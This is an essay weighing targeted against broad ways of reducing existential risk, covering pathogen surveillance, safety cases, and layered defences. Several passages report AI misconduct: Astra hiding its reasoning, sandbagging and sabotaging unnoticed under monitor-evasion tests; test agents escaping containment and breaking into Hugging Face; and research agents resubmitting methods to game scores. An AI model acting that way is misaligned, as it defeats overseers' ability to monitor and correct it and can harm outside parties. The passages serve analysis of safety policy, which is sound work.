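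A response that starts 13 days earlier faces a tenth as many infections. Contact tracers who could not follow 10,000 cases might manage 1,000, and vaccine developers get almost two more weeks. Research that makes reading genetic fragments ten times cheaper would therefore allow this earlier start without a bigger budget. But infections more than triple if samples wait a week for analysis, and shortening that wait may require better logistics, such as a new courier contract, rather than more research.

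In the earlier example of the laboratory technician infected with an altered influenza virus, a routine hospital test might well come back positive for influenza, and the infection would then look like an ordinary winter case. A laboratory that reads the full genetic sequence would see that the virus is unusual. Someone there then has to know whom to call, and the person they call needs the authority to start tracing contacts, or the 13 days will go unused.

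### Rules that require proof of safety

If a law forbids developers to release an AI model until they prove it is safe, and nobody knows how to prove that, the law's effect depends on the regulator. A strict regulator has to refuse every application, which amounts to a ban, while a lenient one accepts whatever evidence developers can offer, so the law mainly creates paperwork. People who want AI development to stop might welcome a ban, so the law could still have some value without technical research. But a government under pressure from companies and rival states is unlikely to maintain a ban for long, and if it settles for the available evidence, the quality of that evidence limits how well the law can work.

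Engineers in other dangerous industries present this evidence in a safety case, which Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) define in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (28 September 2026), OpenAI proposed that developers be required to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any reinforcement learning on a frontier model. It called full safety cases an aspiration, because models show new and unexpected behaviour at each level of ability, which makes it hard to match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power.

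A Chinese-language article by 卜, *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, gives more detail on OpenAI's safety guidelines for AI training. Developers must document how they train the model to behave well, contain it and monitor it. A member of another team then writes a dissenting report that looks for flaws in the argument. Senior leaders, including the chief scientist and the head of safety, review the case, and any one of them can veto the training run. If nobody responds to a high-priority alert in time, the run pauses automatically. These rules mostly concern people, who still need technical evidence to know when to stop a dangerous run.

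Some evidence about how AI models behave has become harder to get. Many models write out their reasoning before they act, so a monitor can raise an alarm if a model writes that it intends to cheat. OpenAI found that Astra controls its written reasoning better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and is less likely to include incriminating information. When testers pushed Astra to evade the monitors, it could deliberately do badly on tests without detection and sometimes completed sabotage tasks unnoticed. OpenAI concluded that developers need ways to audit a model besides reading its reasoning.

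The same safety overview reports that, in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, monitors flagged Astra for serious misbehaviour about half as often as Sol. This is encouraging only if the monitors still catch misbehaviour as reliably as before, and the evasion tests give some reason to doubt that. However, OpenAI stresses that Astra hid its behaviour mostly when testers asked it to.

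By November OpenAI had begun to use safety cases and to require a safety review at each stage from training to release, as it explains in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). It also signed agreements for four outside organisations to assess its work. One of them, Apollo Research, will examine four claims, including that monitors would detect the reasoning behind a model's attempt to subvert its developers' intentions. The Astra results are directly relevant to this claim. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz welcomes the agreements but judges that they fall short of Altman's pledge to give evaluators the same access as employees. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently.

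A rule can also depend on research progress. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed that developers agree on a limit on model capabilities and stay below it until their ability to understand and monitor AI reaches a concrete milestone. *OpenAI scientist proposes industry AI limits tied to model intelligence metric* (2026) reports that he would base the limit partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text. The formula is exp(−(1/N) Σ ln pᵢ), where pᵢ is the probability the model gave to the piece that came next and N is the number of pieces. A model that always gives the right piece a probability of one in eight has a perplexity of 8, and a better model has a lower one. Perplexity measures general ability rather than danger, so Pachocki would use other measurements alongside it.

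This proposal needs both researchers and rule-makers, because only research can meet the milestone and a company that stops alone loses ground to its rivals. Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports that OpenAI cited the competitive disadvantage of its own September pause as a reason for common standards. According to Fortune (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, had already urged Pachocki to lead work on an industry standard for keeping models' reasoning readable. He feared that other companies would develop less readable designs further even if OpenAI did not. Lehane wrote in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (September 2026) that OpenAI wanted mandatory national regulation based on capabilities. Regulators can't apply such rules unless someone can measure those capabilities.

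### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for cybersecurity skills got out of their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They also entered some of OpenAI's internal systems. OpenAI says the agents were trying to complete the tests.

Some of the failures were technical. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI found its training may have accidentally encouraged the behaviour. When the proper tools didn't work, agents learned to get around the restrictions and were sometimes rewarded for it. The containment was also too weak for such capable models. CyberScoop's *OpenAI: Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May* reports that OpenAI concluded this was as much a failure of alignment as of security.

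Staff also made mistakes. Around the end of May, an internal team saw agents using the internet when they weren't allowed to. On 27 June a security tool raised an alert, and the staff on call traced it to the agents but decided that the test didn't need to stop. Stopping it would probably have prevented the July break-in while sacrificing very little. But the agents would still have had the tendency that training had rewarded, and a later test could have led to a similar break-in.

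Reporting was poor too. The programmer Willison (2026) points out in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* how late OpenAI learned that it was responsible. It found out when it asked Hugging Face to cancel certain credentials and heard that they had already been cancelled. OpenAI (2026) disclosed its part on 21 July. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI later asked two independent research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to analyse only the events of 7 to 13 July. That period leaves out the decision of 27 June, arguably the easiest point at which to prevent the attack. Alignment research would not address these reporting failures, but a legal duty to report serious incidents and open the full record to outsiders would.

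OpenAI's response combined the two kinds of remedy. It strengthened containment, and it now expects staff to pause an activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false. On 27 June, by contrast, staff needed a reason to stop the test. The new rule only helps if the monitor raises an alert.

### Could technical work solve alignment?

Rohin Shah, an AI alignment researcher, considers alignment a single problem with a fairly specific technical description, and thinks it plausible that a single solution would handle it entirely. If he is right, one success could remove a large part of the risk from AI, whereas a vaccine against one virus leaves people exposed to the next. Because one solution might be enough, the risk is large, and few people work on it, he called alignment the most valuable object-level problem in existential risk, other things being equal. He also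 said that there are reasons to expect progress to be hard, and that he had thought little about existential risks other than AI. He was comparing technical problems with each other, so his argument doesn't show that alignment research is worth more than cross-cutting policy.

Every developer of dangerous systems would also have to adopt a solution, including those who would prefer not to pay for it. An AI system that reliably follows its operator's wishes would not stop that operator from using it to make a weapon.

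AI may help correct alignment failures, or at least speed up the search for solutions. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents try to correct ten known failures, including deception, flattery of users and power-seeking. Five agents running on Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each failure for up to 48 hours. They read the literature, proposed training methods, tried each one on a small model for about 30 minutes and compared results. A method's score on each test was the share of the gap to perfect performance that it closed, so raising a result from 40% to 70% closed half the gap. The researchers combined the tests with a geometric mean, so a method that left even one test unimproved scored zero overall.

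The AI agents' best methods reduced all ten failures, and the gains carried over to a test the agents had never seen and to models up to 4.7 times larger. When 28 experienced researchers proposed ideas for seven of the failures, the best AI method beat the best human idea on all seven. But the humans had at most eight hours and couldn't test and refine their ideas, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts, some of which were bound to score well by luck. On three of the seven failures, no human idea both scored above zero and preserved the model's general abilities, so the agents had little to beat. The researchers who ran the study don't treat this as a direct comparison. They also caught the agents cheating in 2.4% of 1,601 attempts, mostly by resubmitting an unchanged method for another chance at a high score.

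In a further experiment, closer to commercial practice, another Anthropic model, Claude Sonnet 5, spent about 60 hours designing training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 and brought its alignment score to 65%. The released version, which went through Anthropic's full alignment training, scored 72%. Two of the study's three authors work at Anthropic or in its fellowship programme, so independent replication would be valuable.

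Chen and colleagues' study gives mixed support to the idea of a single solution. The agents favoured different methods for different failures, and Chen and colleagues warn that correcting one failure can make another worse. But in some runs the agents reduced all ten failures together. Failures that nobody can measure yet pose a harder problem. Bowkis and colleagues argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) that much alignment research consists of vague tasks whose results are hard to check. Automated researchers could produce convincing work with errors that neither people nor other AI systems notice, and developers would then wrongly believe that a model was safe. Chen and colleagues accept that their results may not extend to such tasks.

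### Research that adds to the danger

Critics of safety research object that it can speed up AI development. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which safety researchers helped develop so that models would do what people want, also made chatbots much easier to sell. Chen and colleagues' apparatus could have a similar effect, since someone could replace its safety tests with tests of general ability and let the agents improve those instead.

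Defenders of the research can reply that it should be judged by how it changes the length of time dangerous systems exist without adequate safeguards. A project that brings dangerous systems forward by two months and safeguards forward by six shortens that period by four months, while one with the figures reversed lengthens it by four. The objection therefore applies more strongly to some projects than to others. A monitor that uses 20% more computing does little to make a model more capable, whereas training that makes a model more reliable probably also makes it more useful. Chen and colleagues worry that automated researchers will improve capabilities faster than alignment, because progress on capabilities is easier to measure. If so, automation could lengthen the dangerous period even while it helps safety researchers.

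The objection to technical research in biology is that an attacker can use what researchers publish. The standard example is the 2011 experiments on H5N1 bird flu, whose results could help health officials recognise a dangerous strain in nature or help someone make one.

Researchers can reduce this risk by choosing their questions carefully and asking others to review what they publish. Before publishing their trial, Hong and colleagues consulted a board of experts in biosecurity, virology and national security, who assessed the risks and approved publication. Two of the trial's funders each had a representative on the board, so it wasn't fully independent. This argument is strongest for defensive research such as analyzing sewage samples, because an attacker could learn very little from it about making a virus. It is much weaker for experiments that make a pathogen more dangerous in order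 to study it. Careful publication does not prevent laboratory leaks, and nobody can withdraw a dangerous result once it is public.

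## Whether the main threats can be identified in advance

Researchers who test AI models or look for new viruses are betting that those dangers will matter. If nobody can tell which dangers are coming, it may be wiser to improve people's general ability to deal with whatever happens. Several writers have defended this view by imagining a well-meaning person in an earlier century trying to guess what the future will need.

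### Broad and targeted interventions

In the philosophy dissertation *On the Overwhelming Importance of Shaping the Far Future*, Beckstead (2013) distinguished broad from targeted ways of influencing the distant future. Targeted interventions aim at a fairly specific effect, such as preventing an asteroid from hitting the Earth. Broad interventions, such as better education for talented young people, rely on ripple effects that nobody can foresee in detail. Some of those young people may later solve problems that nobody has thought of yet. Beckstead described the two types as ends of a spectrum and put teaching children to be good stewards of the future somewhere in the middle.

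Beckstead's talk *How to compare broad and targeted attempts to shape the far future* (2013) distinguishes targeted work, which deals with specific challenges that humanity will face, from broad work, which improves humanity's capacity to deal with many possible challenges. Cross-cutting policy is broad in this sense, but some of it is much broader than the rest. A plan for distributing food after a catastrophe covers many hazards but has a specific purpose, whereas promoting peace or better schooling is far more open-ended. An argument for favouring schooling over asteroid defence may therefore do little to support favouring a food plan over AI testing.

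The word "broad" can also refer to how an intervention works. The EA Forum's *Broad vs. narrow interventions*, an encyclopedia entry on a website for effective altruists, distinguishes between the number of causal paths linking an action to its goal and the number of steps in each path. Distributing bed nets saves lives by one path with three steps: a charity hands out a net, a family hangs it up, and the net keeps mosquitoes away. Promoting peace could reduce existential risk by countless paths, each with many steps. Some effective altruists therefore use "broad" and "narrow" for the number of paths, and "direct" and "indirect" for the number of steps.

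A plan is less likely to work if it needs more steps, but having several paths to the goal can make up for this. If every step has an 80% chance of working, a four-step path works 41% of the time (0.8⁴) and a ten-step path only 11% of the time (0.8¹⁰). With five independent ten-step paths, the chance that at least one works is 43%, or 1 − (1 − 0.8¹⁰)⁵, about the same as for the single four-step path. But the paths may not be independent. If all five begin with parliament passing the same law, and the law has a 20% chance of passing, the plan has at most a 20% chance of success.

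### The argument from past ignorance

Beckstead imagines someone in 1500 who reads a novel about a telephone and decides to help people in the future communicate quickly over long distances. Designing telephones would be pointless, because he knows nothing about how they might work. He would do better to become a teacher, or to oppose political and religious threats to science, and let later generations invent the telephone.

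Tomasik (2013), in *Charity Cost-Effectiveness in an Uncertain World*, considers an altruist in 1800 who knows almost nothing of modern physics, biology, economics or computing. This person would almost certainly fail to pick the specific issue that would matter most centuries later, but might have guessed that world peace, philosophical reflection and institutions that help people cooperate would still be valuable. Tomasik suspects these remain among the best options today.

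The independent writer Gwern Branwen, quoted in the EA Forum entry, imagines an Englishman in 1500 who decides that preventing the end of humanity is the most important task possible and spends his life studying the Devil and the Apocalypse. His research is worthless. He could instead have contributed a little, through work, investment or scientific discovery, to the wealth that later paid for vaccines and space programmes. In *Optimal existential risk reduction investment* (2014), Branwen therefore favours economic growth and technological progress, with spending on existential risk rising gradually as people get richer.

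Together, the examples suggest an argument with four premises:

1. People in earlier centuries could not have identified the specific problems that would matter most later.
2. People today are in much the same position.
3. General improvements would have helped then and will help now.
4. Later generations will have the time and ability to deal with specific problems as they appear.

The argument is persuasive for problems centuries away, but much weaker for an AI system or engineered virus that might cause a catastrophe within ten years.

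Tomasik doubts only that people can guess a specific area of focus "more than a few decades out", and adds that anyone who could guess one with reasonable precision might achieve a great deal. People worried about the next decade have much more evidence than his altruist did. Virologists have already made bird flu strains that spread more easily among mammals, and in July 2026 AI agents broke out of a test environment and into another company's systems. Researchers can study these specific developments, though they don't show that either technology will cause a catastrophe.

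Targeted work can also be worthwhile when researchers have probably picked the wrong threat. Let c be the chance that they have picked the right one, t the reduction in total risk if they have, and b the reduction from spending the same money on broad work. If work on the wrong threat achieves nothing, targeted work is better when c is greater than b/t. For example, if a correct guess makes targeted work ten times as effective as broad work, researchers need only more than a 10% chance of being right. The altruist of 1800 probably had a much smaller chance than that. A researcher choosing between AI and engineered pandemics today may have a much larger one, though nobody knows how much larger t is than b.

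The premise about later generations fails more clearly. Beckstead's telephone example depends on three conditions: future people will want the thing, they will be vastly better at producing it, and nobody has a very effective way to work on it directly now. Future people will certainly want to avoid extinction. They may also be better at preventing it, but a safeguard, unlike a telephone, is useless if it arrives after extinction. Technicians can also work on the risks directly now by monitoring AI agents and searching sewage for new viruses, though neither method is complete.

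Beckstead gave the example while discussing whether people should sacrifice everything else for a tiny chance of an infinitely good outcome, not as an objection to this sort of work. He suggested that they could leave the search for such an outcome to their descendants. Earlier in the dissertation, he calls reducing existential risk potentially the most attractive way to shape the far future, partly because it works even if people know very little about what that future will be like. He also thinks it reasonable to assess in detail which specific existential risks are largest and how to reduce them. He favours indirect methods such as education mainly for smaller lasting changes in values or institutions, whose effects are much harder to predict.

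A short deadline is also a problem for much broad work. If a government improves its primary schools this year, a ten-year-old pupil will be twenty in a decade, too young to run a laboratory or a ministry. Officials could write and rehearse an emergency food plan much sooner. So if a catastrophe may come within ten years, that weakens the case for education heavily and the case for disaster planning only slightly.

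The historical examples are also somewhat selective. The physicist Leo Szilard realised in 1933 that a nuclear chain reaction might be possible, twelve years before the first atomic bombs, and in 1939 he tried to persuade other physicists to keep their results from Nazi Germany. He identified the danger early enough to act on it, although he only partly succeeded. But a person can also foresee a danger long before there is much useful technical work to do on it. Alan Turing suggested in 1951 that machines would at some stage take control. He may yet prove right, but an engineer who tried to build safeguards that year would have had no idea what modern AI systems would look like.

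### Whether broad work is reliably good

People disagree about which general improvements reduce risk, even in the long run. Branwen favours growth and technology, which led to vaccines but also to nuclear weapons. Tomasik leaves both off his list because faster technological progress may do more harm than good. He reports that Beckstead's 2013 talk recommended better coordination, capability, motives and information. Tomasik agrees about coordination and motives but worries that better information and greater capability also help people build dangerous things.

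Beckstead similarly conceded in the talk that broad approaches are more likely to increase bad things as well as good ones. He still thought faster growth was very likely positive, because rising living standards tend to make people more tolerant and cooperative. Tomasik reports that he concluded broad approaches look more reliably good, while some targeted approaches could produce unusually large gains if people do them well. He found it unclear where on the spectrum to work, so citing him as an advocate of broad work overstates his position.

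Tomasik has a rough method for dealing with considerations that nobody has thought of yet. People score each consideration they have discovered, positive if it favours the action, and use the scores to estimate whether the undiscovered ones favour it on average. In his example, a boy called Andrew keeps changing his mind about donating blood as he learns new facts, which he scores 3, −5, −2, 10 and −1. The average is 1 and the standard error is 2.6, so Andrew has little idea whether the facts he hasn't learned yet favour donating on average. With 100 scores of the same average and spread, the standard error would fall to about 0.6, and he could be fairly confident that the remaining facts favour donating on average, although the next one might still count against it.

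A store of masks looks good by this method because it is hard to think of serious ways it could make a pandemic worse. Faster growth gets large scores, both positive and negative. But the method treats discoveries as if they were independent draws from a fixed distribution. Tomasik quotes Magnus Vinding's objection that new considerations interact in complex ways and may change the values people used to score the old ones.

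### Ord's reply

Ord (2020) argues in *The Precipice* that comparisons with earlier centuries can be misleading. According to the EA Forum entry's summary, he holds that most existential risk now comes from human activity, particularly from technologies developed since about the middle of the twentieth century. Targeted work on those technologies should therefore achieve much more than similar work could have in the past. He also thinks targeted work is far more neglected than broad work.

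Even with perfect information, the Englishman of 1500 would have found little human-made existential risk to reduce, because nobody could yet build a nuclear weapon or alter a virus. His failure is therefore weak evidence about how well people can identify threats when they can inspect the dangerous technology in a laboratory.

Broad work may also achieve more than it used to, though. Preventing a war between great powers is worth more now than it was in 1800 because some of them have nuclear weapons. Ord's point about recent technologies shows that targeted work has become more valuable, but not that its value has risen more than that of promoting peace. Ord supports that further claim by appealing to neglectedness.

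People can also recognise a danger without knowing what form it will take. The risks from AI include a system that escapes its operators' control, a system that helps a terrorist make a pathogen, and a government that uses AI to make its rule permanent. A test designed for one of these threats may be useless for the others. Even if researchers choose the right threat, AI systems may change before the work is finished. Monitoring a model's written reasoning becomes much less useful if developers build models that reason without writing anything down. Some technical research is less exposed to this problem. Sewage monitoring that can detect any spreading virus, for example, covers a fairly broad range of biological threats.

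The list of serious threats can also change as scientists learn more. Ord told the Los Angeles Review of Books that when he started writing *The Precipice*, he assumed he could rule out a runaway greenhouse effect like the one that reshaped Venus. He found good papers arguing against this possibility on Earth, but concluded that scientists had not settled the question. Related scenarios, in which temperatures might rise by tens of degrees, were also hard to rule out. Ord is an expert on existential risk, but he had dismissed this danger too quickly, and he found that out by reading research on it specifically.

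If Ord is right, his reply supports targeted policy as well as technical research, because a law on frontier AI addresses a known recent technology as directly as a test of an AI model does.

### New technologies and new dangers

Ord's reply also leaves open what happens with technologies that people have yet to invent. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most of the balls so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. People can't put a ball back, because they can't easily uninvent a technology.

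Bostrom asks what would have happened if nuclear weapons had been easy to make. A bomb requires enriched uranium or plutonium, which are hard to obtain. If someone could have made one at home from ordinary materials, a few people out of billions would probably have used it to destroy cities. Nobody in 1933 could be sure that a bomb would require materials that are so hard to obtain. He also describes technologies that would give states an incentive to strike first or give many people an incentive to each do a little damage, and experiments whose danger scientists discover too late.

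Bostrom's hypothesis is that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". In this condition, the world has limited ability to stop individuals from doing serious harm or to solve global problems that require cooperation, and people's motives vary enough that some would destroy civilisation even if doing so badly harmed them. Devastation means an event at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or the loss of more than half of global economic output for over a decade. Such an event would be a global catastrophe but not necessarily an existential one. Bostrom argues that it would be unreasonable to be confident that the hypothesis is false, but doesn't claim to have shown that it is true.

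Bostrom's urn argument gets part of its force from repetition. If each major invention has a chance q of being a black ball, the chance of at least one in n inventions is 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ. If q is one in a thousand and n is 500, that chance is about 39%. If AI speeds up research, people will make those 500 inventions sooner. The formula assumes that inventions are independent, but a better vaccine makes the next virus less dangerous, and people can change the order of inventions by funding protective ones first, which Bostrom also supports.

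Bostrom discusses four ways to protect a vulnerable world: restricting technological development, changing people's motives, much stronger preventive policing, and much stronger global governance. He thinks only the last two could stabilise such a world in general. His extreme example of policing is a "high-tech panopticon", in which everyone wears a device with cameras and microphones, software checks the recordings, and officials intervene if someone seems to be building a weapon. He calculates that this would take less than 1% of world economic output if it cost $140 per person per year.

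The harm from such surveillance would far outweigh its financial cost. If software monitored 8 billion people and wrongly flagged one in 100,000 each day, it would raise 80,000 false alarms daily. People would lose their privacy, and many would avoid lawful research or political activity that might look suspicious. Above all, a government could use the same system to find and imprison its opponents, perhaps permanently.

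Bostrom acknowledges that such a system could itself increase existential risk. If it cut the risk of an existential catastrophe caused by terrorists from 2% to 0.5% but created a 2% chance of permanent dictatorship, the total risk would rise to about 2.5%. Nobody has reliable figures for either effect, but a general control can protect against every unknown technology and still be a bad policy if it creates more risk than it removes.

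Knowing the particular threat makes it easier to control. If the danger comes from the most capable AI models, a regulator can inspect the few companies that train them instead of watching 8 billion people. If it comes from made-to-order DNA, companies can screen orders. These measures would miss a civilisation-destroying technology that anyone could make from kitchen supplies, but someone who thinks such a technology fairly unlikely may reasonably accept that gap to avoid universal surveillance. Governments can also build general capacities that are less dangerous than universal surveillance, such as a scientific body that assesses new technologies and a procedure for stopping an experiment quickly. The scientific body would still need technical research to recognise a civilisation-destroying technology.

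### Vulnerabilities, cascades and accumulation

Some critics argue that researchers should not start by searching for the main threats. *Governing Boring Apocalypses* (Liu, Lauta and Maas, 2018) argues that a civilisation could end through slow or unremarkable processes as well as one spectacular event. It calls for direct study of vulnerabilities and exposures, including those that make an otherwise survivable hazard fatal. *Democratising Risk* (Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp, 2021) criticises the study of existential risk for concentrating on hazards and relying too heavily on one set of moral and technological assumptions. It calls for a wider range of research methods and more public say in how societies handle these risks.

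Part of the objection is that an official who lists each hazard with its own probability would miss how one hazard can make others more likely, even if every number on the list were right. Suppose a crop failure, a financial crisis and a war each have a 10% chance of happening in a given year. If they are independent, the probability of all three happening in the same year is 0.1%. But if a crop failure raises the chance of a financial crisis to 50%, and the two together raise the chance of war to 50%, the probability of all three is at least 2.5% (0.1 × 0.5 × 0.5), or 25 times as high.

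Atoosa Kasirzadeh applies a similar idea to AI in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*. She contrasts decisive risk, in which a very capable AI system causes a sudden catastrophe, with accumulative risk, in which smaller harms build up and reinforce one another. Her examples of such harms are manipulation, insecure computer systems, surveillance, loss of trust, economic disruption and violations of rights. Each harm weakens institutions a little, until an event they could once have survived causes an irreversible collapse.

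On this account, developers could test every model properly and still miss the danger. A test might show that one trading program is safe, but not what happens when thousands of banks use similar programs and all sell at once. A test of a chatbot's honesty won't measure how far people have stopped believing photographs, recordings and election results. Harms like these also have no obvious point at which a regulator should step in, and each company can truthfully say that its own product made little difference.

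Slow harm gives people more time to notice and respond. Banks can change their programs after a bad week, and voters can demand new laws. Kasirzadeh's account holds only if the harms build up faster than people correct them, or damage the institutions that would correct them, as an erosion of trust might. The final collapse must also be irreversible, which is a much stronger claim than that AI will cause serious trouble. Her paper describes how this could happen but doesn't measure how likely it is. An accumulative catastrophe is a possibility worth taking seriously, but the evidence so far doesn't show that it is more likely than a decisive one.

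Defenders of targeted work also reply that diagnosing a systemic problem doesn't by itself identify an effective policy. A government might accept that public distrust makes every catastrophe worse and still not know how to reduce it. It could fund public broadcasters, require labels on AI-generated images or publish more of its own data, but any of these might work, fail or increase distrust. By comparison, a company that discovers a way its AI agents could escape a test environment at least knows which flaw it has to fix.

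Connections between systems can also make the effects of a policy harder to predict. Linking two countries' power grids makes small blackouts rarer, because each country can help the other when a power station fails, but it may also let a large failure spread from one country to the other. Whether the link is a good idea depends on how often each kind of failure happens and whether engineers can disconnect the grids in time, so a government has to study the particular grids before deciding.

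A systemic study can be very useful when it identifies specific weaknesses. If engineers find that hospitals, water pumps and telephone masts in a region would all fail within a day of a power cut, the government can buy generators and test them. The generators would help whether a storm, a cyberattack or a mistake by an AI agent cut the power. Planners don't need to predict the cause, but they do need to know how long the pumps can run without power.

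## How far response and recovery can protect against these threats

Backup generators and food stores help people survive a catastrophe that people failed to prevent. This does not show how much they lower the risk of extinction, because a disaster must pass through several stages before it kills everyone, and people can try to stop it at each one.

### Three layers of defence

*Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction* (Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg, 2020) describes three defence layers. Prevention lowers the chance that a catastrophe happens. Response lowers the chance that it grows into a severe global catastrophe, and includes preparations that limit the damage. Resilience lowers the chance that a severe global catastrophe ends in extinction, either by killing everyone or by leaving survivors who never recover.

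A threat has to get past all three layers to cause extinction, so the probability of extinction is

p = c × g × e

where c is the chance that the threat causes a catastrophe, g is the chance that this catastrophe becomes global, and e is the chance that the global catastrophe then causes extinction.

Suppose c is 20%, g is 50% and e is 10%. Then p is 1%, and halving any one of the three factors halves p to 0.5%. But the effect of cutting a factor by five percentage points depends on which factor is cut. It lowers p to 0.75% for c, 0.9% for g and 0.5% for e. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues therefore advise asking how many times people could halve each factor, instead of how many percentage points they could remove.

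A probability close to 100% is often hard to halve. For example, if a large asteroid hits the Earth, the catastrophe will almost certainly be global, and nobody can do much about that after the impact. Money does more good spent on deflecting asteroids or securing food production.

The formula measures only extinction risk. In the example, the chance of a global catastrophe is c × g, or 10%. Halving e doesn't change that chance, while halving c lowers it to 5%. Someone who mainly wants to protect people alive today therefore has a reason to prefer prevention, even where resilience would reduce extinction risk just as much.

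Diminishing returns favour spreading a large budget over all three layers. Suppose the first halving of any factor costs $10 million, the second $20 million and the third $40 million. A donor who spends $70 million on one layer halves that factor three times, which lowers p from 1% to about 0.13%. If she instead spends the money on one halving in each layer and a second halving in two of them, she gets five halvings, and p falls to about 0.03%.

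With only $10 million, she can afford one halving, so all her money goes to one layer. Splitting a small budget can even waste it. If a research team needs $10 million to produce anything useful, giving three teams $3.3 million each achieves nothing. *When is defense in depth unhelpful?* (Oscar Delaney, writing as OscarD, 2025) makes this point about people as well as money, noting that someone with one full-time researcher to assign may do best to keep that person on one layer.

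### An engineered pandemic

Cotton-Barratt and colleagues also classify threats by how they get past each layer. In one of their examples, terrorists release an engineered virus that eventually kills everyone. This is a malicious risk because the terrorists intend to do harm. It is a cascading risk because the damage grows in many moderate steps, as each patient infects a few others. And it is a vector risk because people carry the virus wherever they go.

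General disaster capacity does almost nothing to prevent such an attack, since food stockpiles and hospital beds don't stop anyone from making a virus. Some other cross-cutting policies may help. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues suggest combating extremism and restricting access to dangerous information, either of which could reduce several risks from malicious actors at once.

Disaster capacity is much more useful at the response layer, because a cascading threat gives people many chances to intervene. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues recommend detecting the damage early, keeping response teams and plans ready to act quickly, and making sure the disaster can't disable the response.

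How much response and recovery can help depends on the pathogen. In their review *Extinction of the human species*, ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins (2025) describe two scenarios from Gopal and colleagues. In the "wildfire" scenario, one or more pathogens spread so destructively that food, water, power and policing break down. A government that could keep power stations staffed and deliver food would save many lives, including those of people who never catch the disease. In the "stealth" scenario, a pathogen with a long incubation period infects most of humanity before anyone falls ill. Emergency services would have nothing to respond to until very late, so the outcome would depend much more on whether a laboratory had detected an unfamiliar genetic sequence in sewage.

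To get past the resilience layer, the virus would have to reach nearly everyone, including isolated peoples and submarine crews, and kill nearly all of them. ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins know of no credible account of how a natural pandemic alone could do this. For engineered pathogens, they report that Millett and Snyder-Beattie consider extinction extremely unlikely, whereas Ord puts the risk as high as 1 in 30 for the coming century. Ord's broader definition of existential catastrophe may explain part of the gap. If Millett and Snyder-Beattie are right, e is already tiny, and halving it again would reduce extinction risk very little. Beckstead has similarly argued that new disaster shelters would add only a little protection, because isolated peoples, submarine crews and existing shelters already provide some.

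Mirror bacteria, hypothetical organisms whose molecules are mirror images of those in all known life, would be harder to escape. In 2024 a group of leading biologists called for a halt to research aimed at making them, because they might evade the immune systems of people, animals and plants. Quarantine would do little against an organism that could spread through soil and wildlife, and stored food would eventually run out if crops kept dying. Prevention is by far the most promising layer of defence, and a ban on making the bacteria would be a targeted policy rather than a cross-cutting one.

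### A hostile AI agent

Cotton-Barratt and colleagues give the example of an AI agent that improves unexpectedly fast and kills humans to stop them from interfering with its objectives. In 2020 they classified this as an unseen risk, one whose creators are unaware of the danger, because nobody knew of a machine-learning algorithm that could behave this way. That label fits less well after the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, since developers can now hardly claim to be unaware that agents might escape their test environments. Under the 2020 classification, an AI catastrophe today might count as an accident, meaning that its creators foresaw the possibility but didn't intend it. This helps prevention slightly, because engineers can design safeguards against a failure they have already seen on a smaller scale.

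General disaster capacity doesn't make an AI model safer, so it contributes very little to prevention. Its value for response depends on how fast the AI agent gains power. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues classify the agent as a leverage risk, meaning the damage grows enormously in a few steps, such as one improvement to an algorithm. People then have few opportunities to respond, though blocking even one step would be very valuable. Those who could block a step are mostly the people who control the computers, not disaster responders such as flood-relief teams.

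The resilience layer is weaker still because this is also an agency risk, meaning that the agent is deliberately trying to reach everyone. Unlike a virus, a hostile agent could find out where shelters are, wait for their supplies to run low, or attack the people who restock them.

People disagree about how hard it would be for an AI to cause human extinction. Michael Vermeer, a scientist at RAND, argues in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* that it would not be easy. Existential Risk Observatory's *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* replies that once people had lost control, they would probably never regain it, so the AI could take billions of years to carry out its plan.

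This reply is strong if the loss of control is permanent. Even if an AI had only a 1% chance of wiping out the survivors in any given year, their chance of lasting 500 years would be less than 1% (0.99⁵⁰⁰). Vermeer's argument still has some force, because a slow catastrophe gives people time to fight back. But shelters and food would then have to help people regain control, not just keep them alive. The formula also leaves out permanent AI rule over living people, because e would then be zero.

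### When the layers fail together

OscarD's main objection to defence in depth is that layers add little protection if the same thing can break all of them. If a building's alarms, cameras and digital locks share one power supply, a burglar can disable all three by cutting one cable. An intelligent adversary makes this worse, because it can look for the weakest point in each layer. OscarD argues that no number of consumer firewalls and antivirus programs would keep out a state's best hackers, so one very secure layer would be better than many weak ones.

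The formula p = c × g × e remains correct in such cases, because g and e are conditional probabilities. Estimating e from threats in general is a mistake, because only threats that have already got past the first two layers reach the last one.

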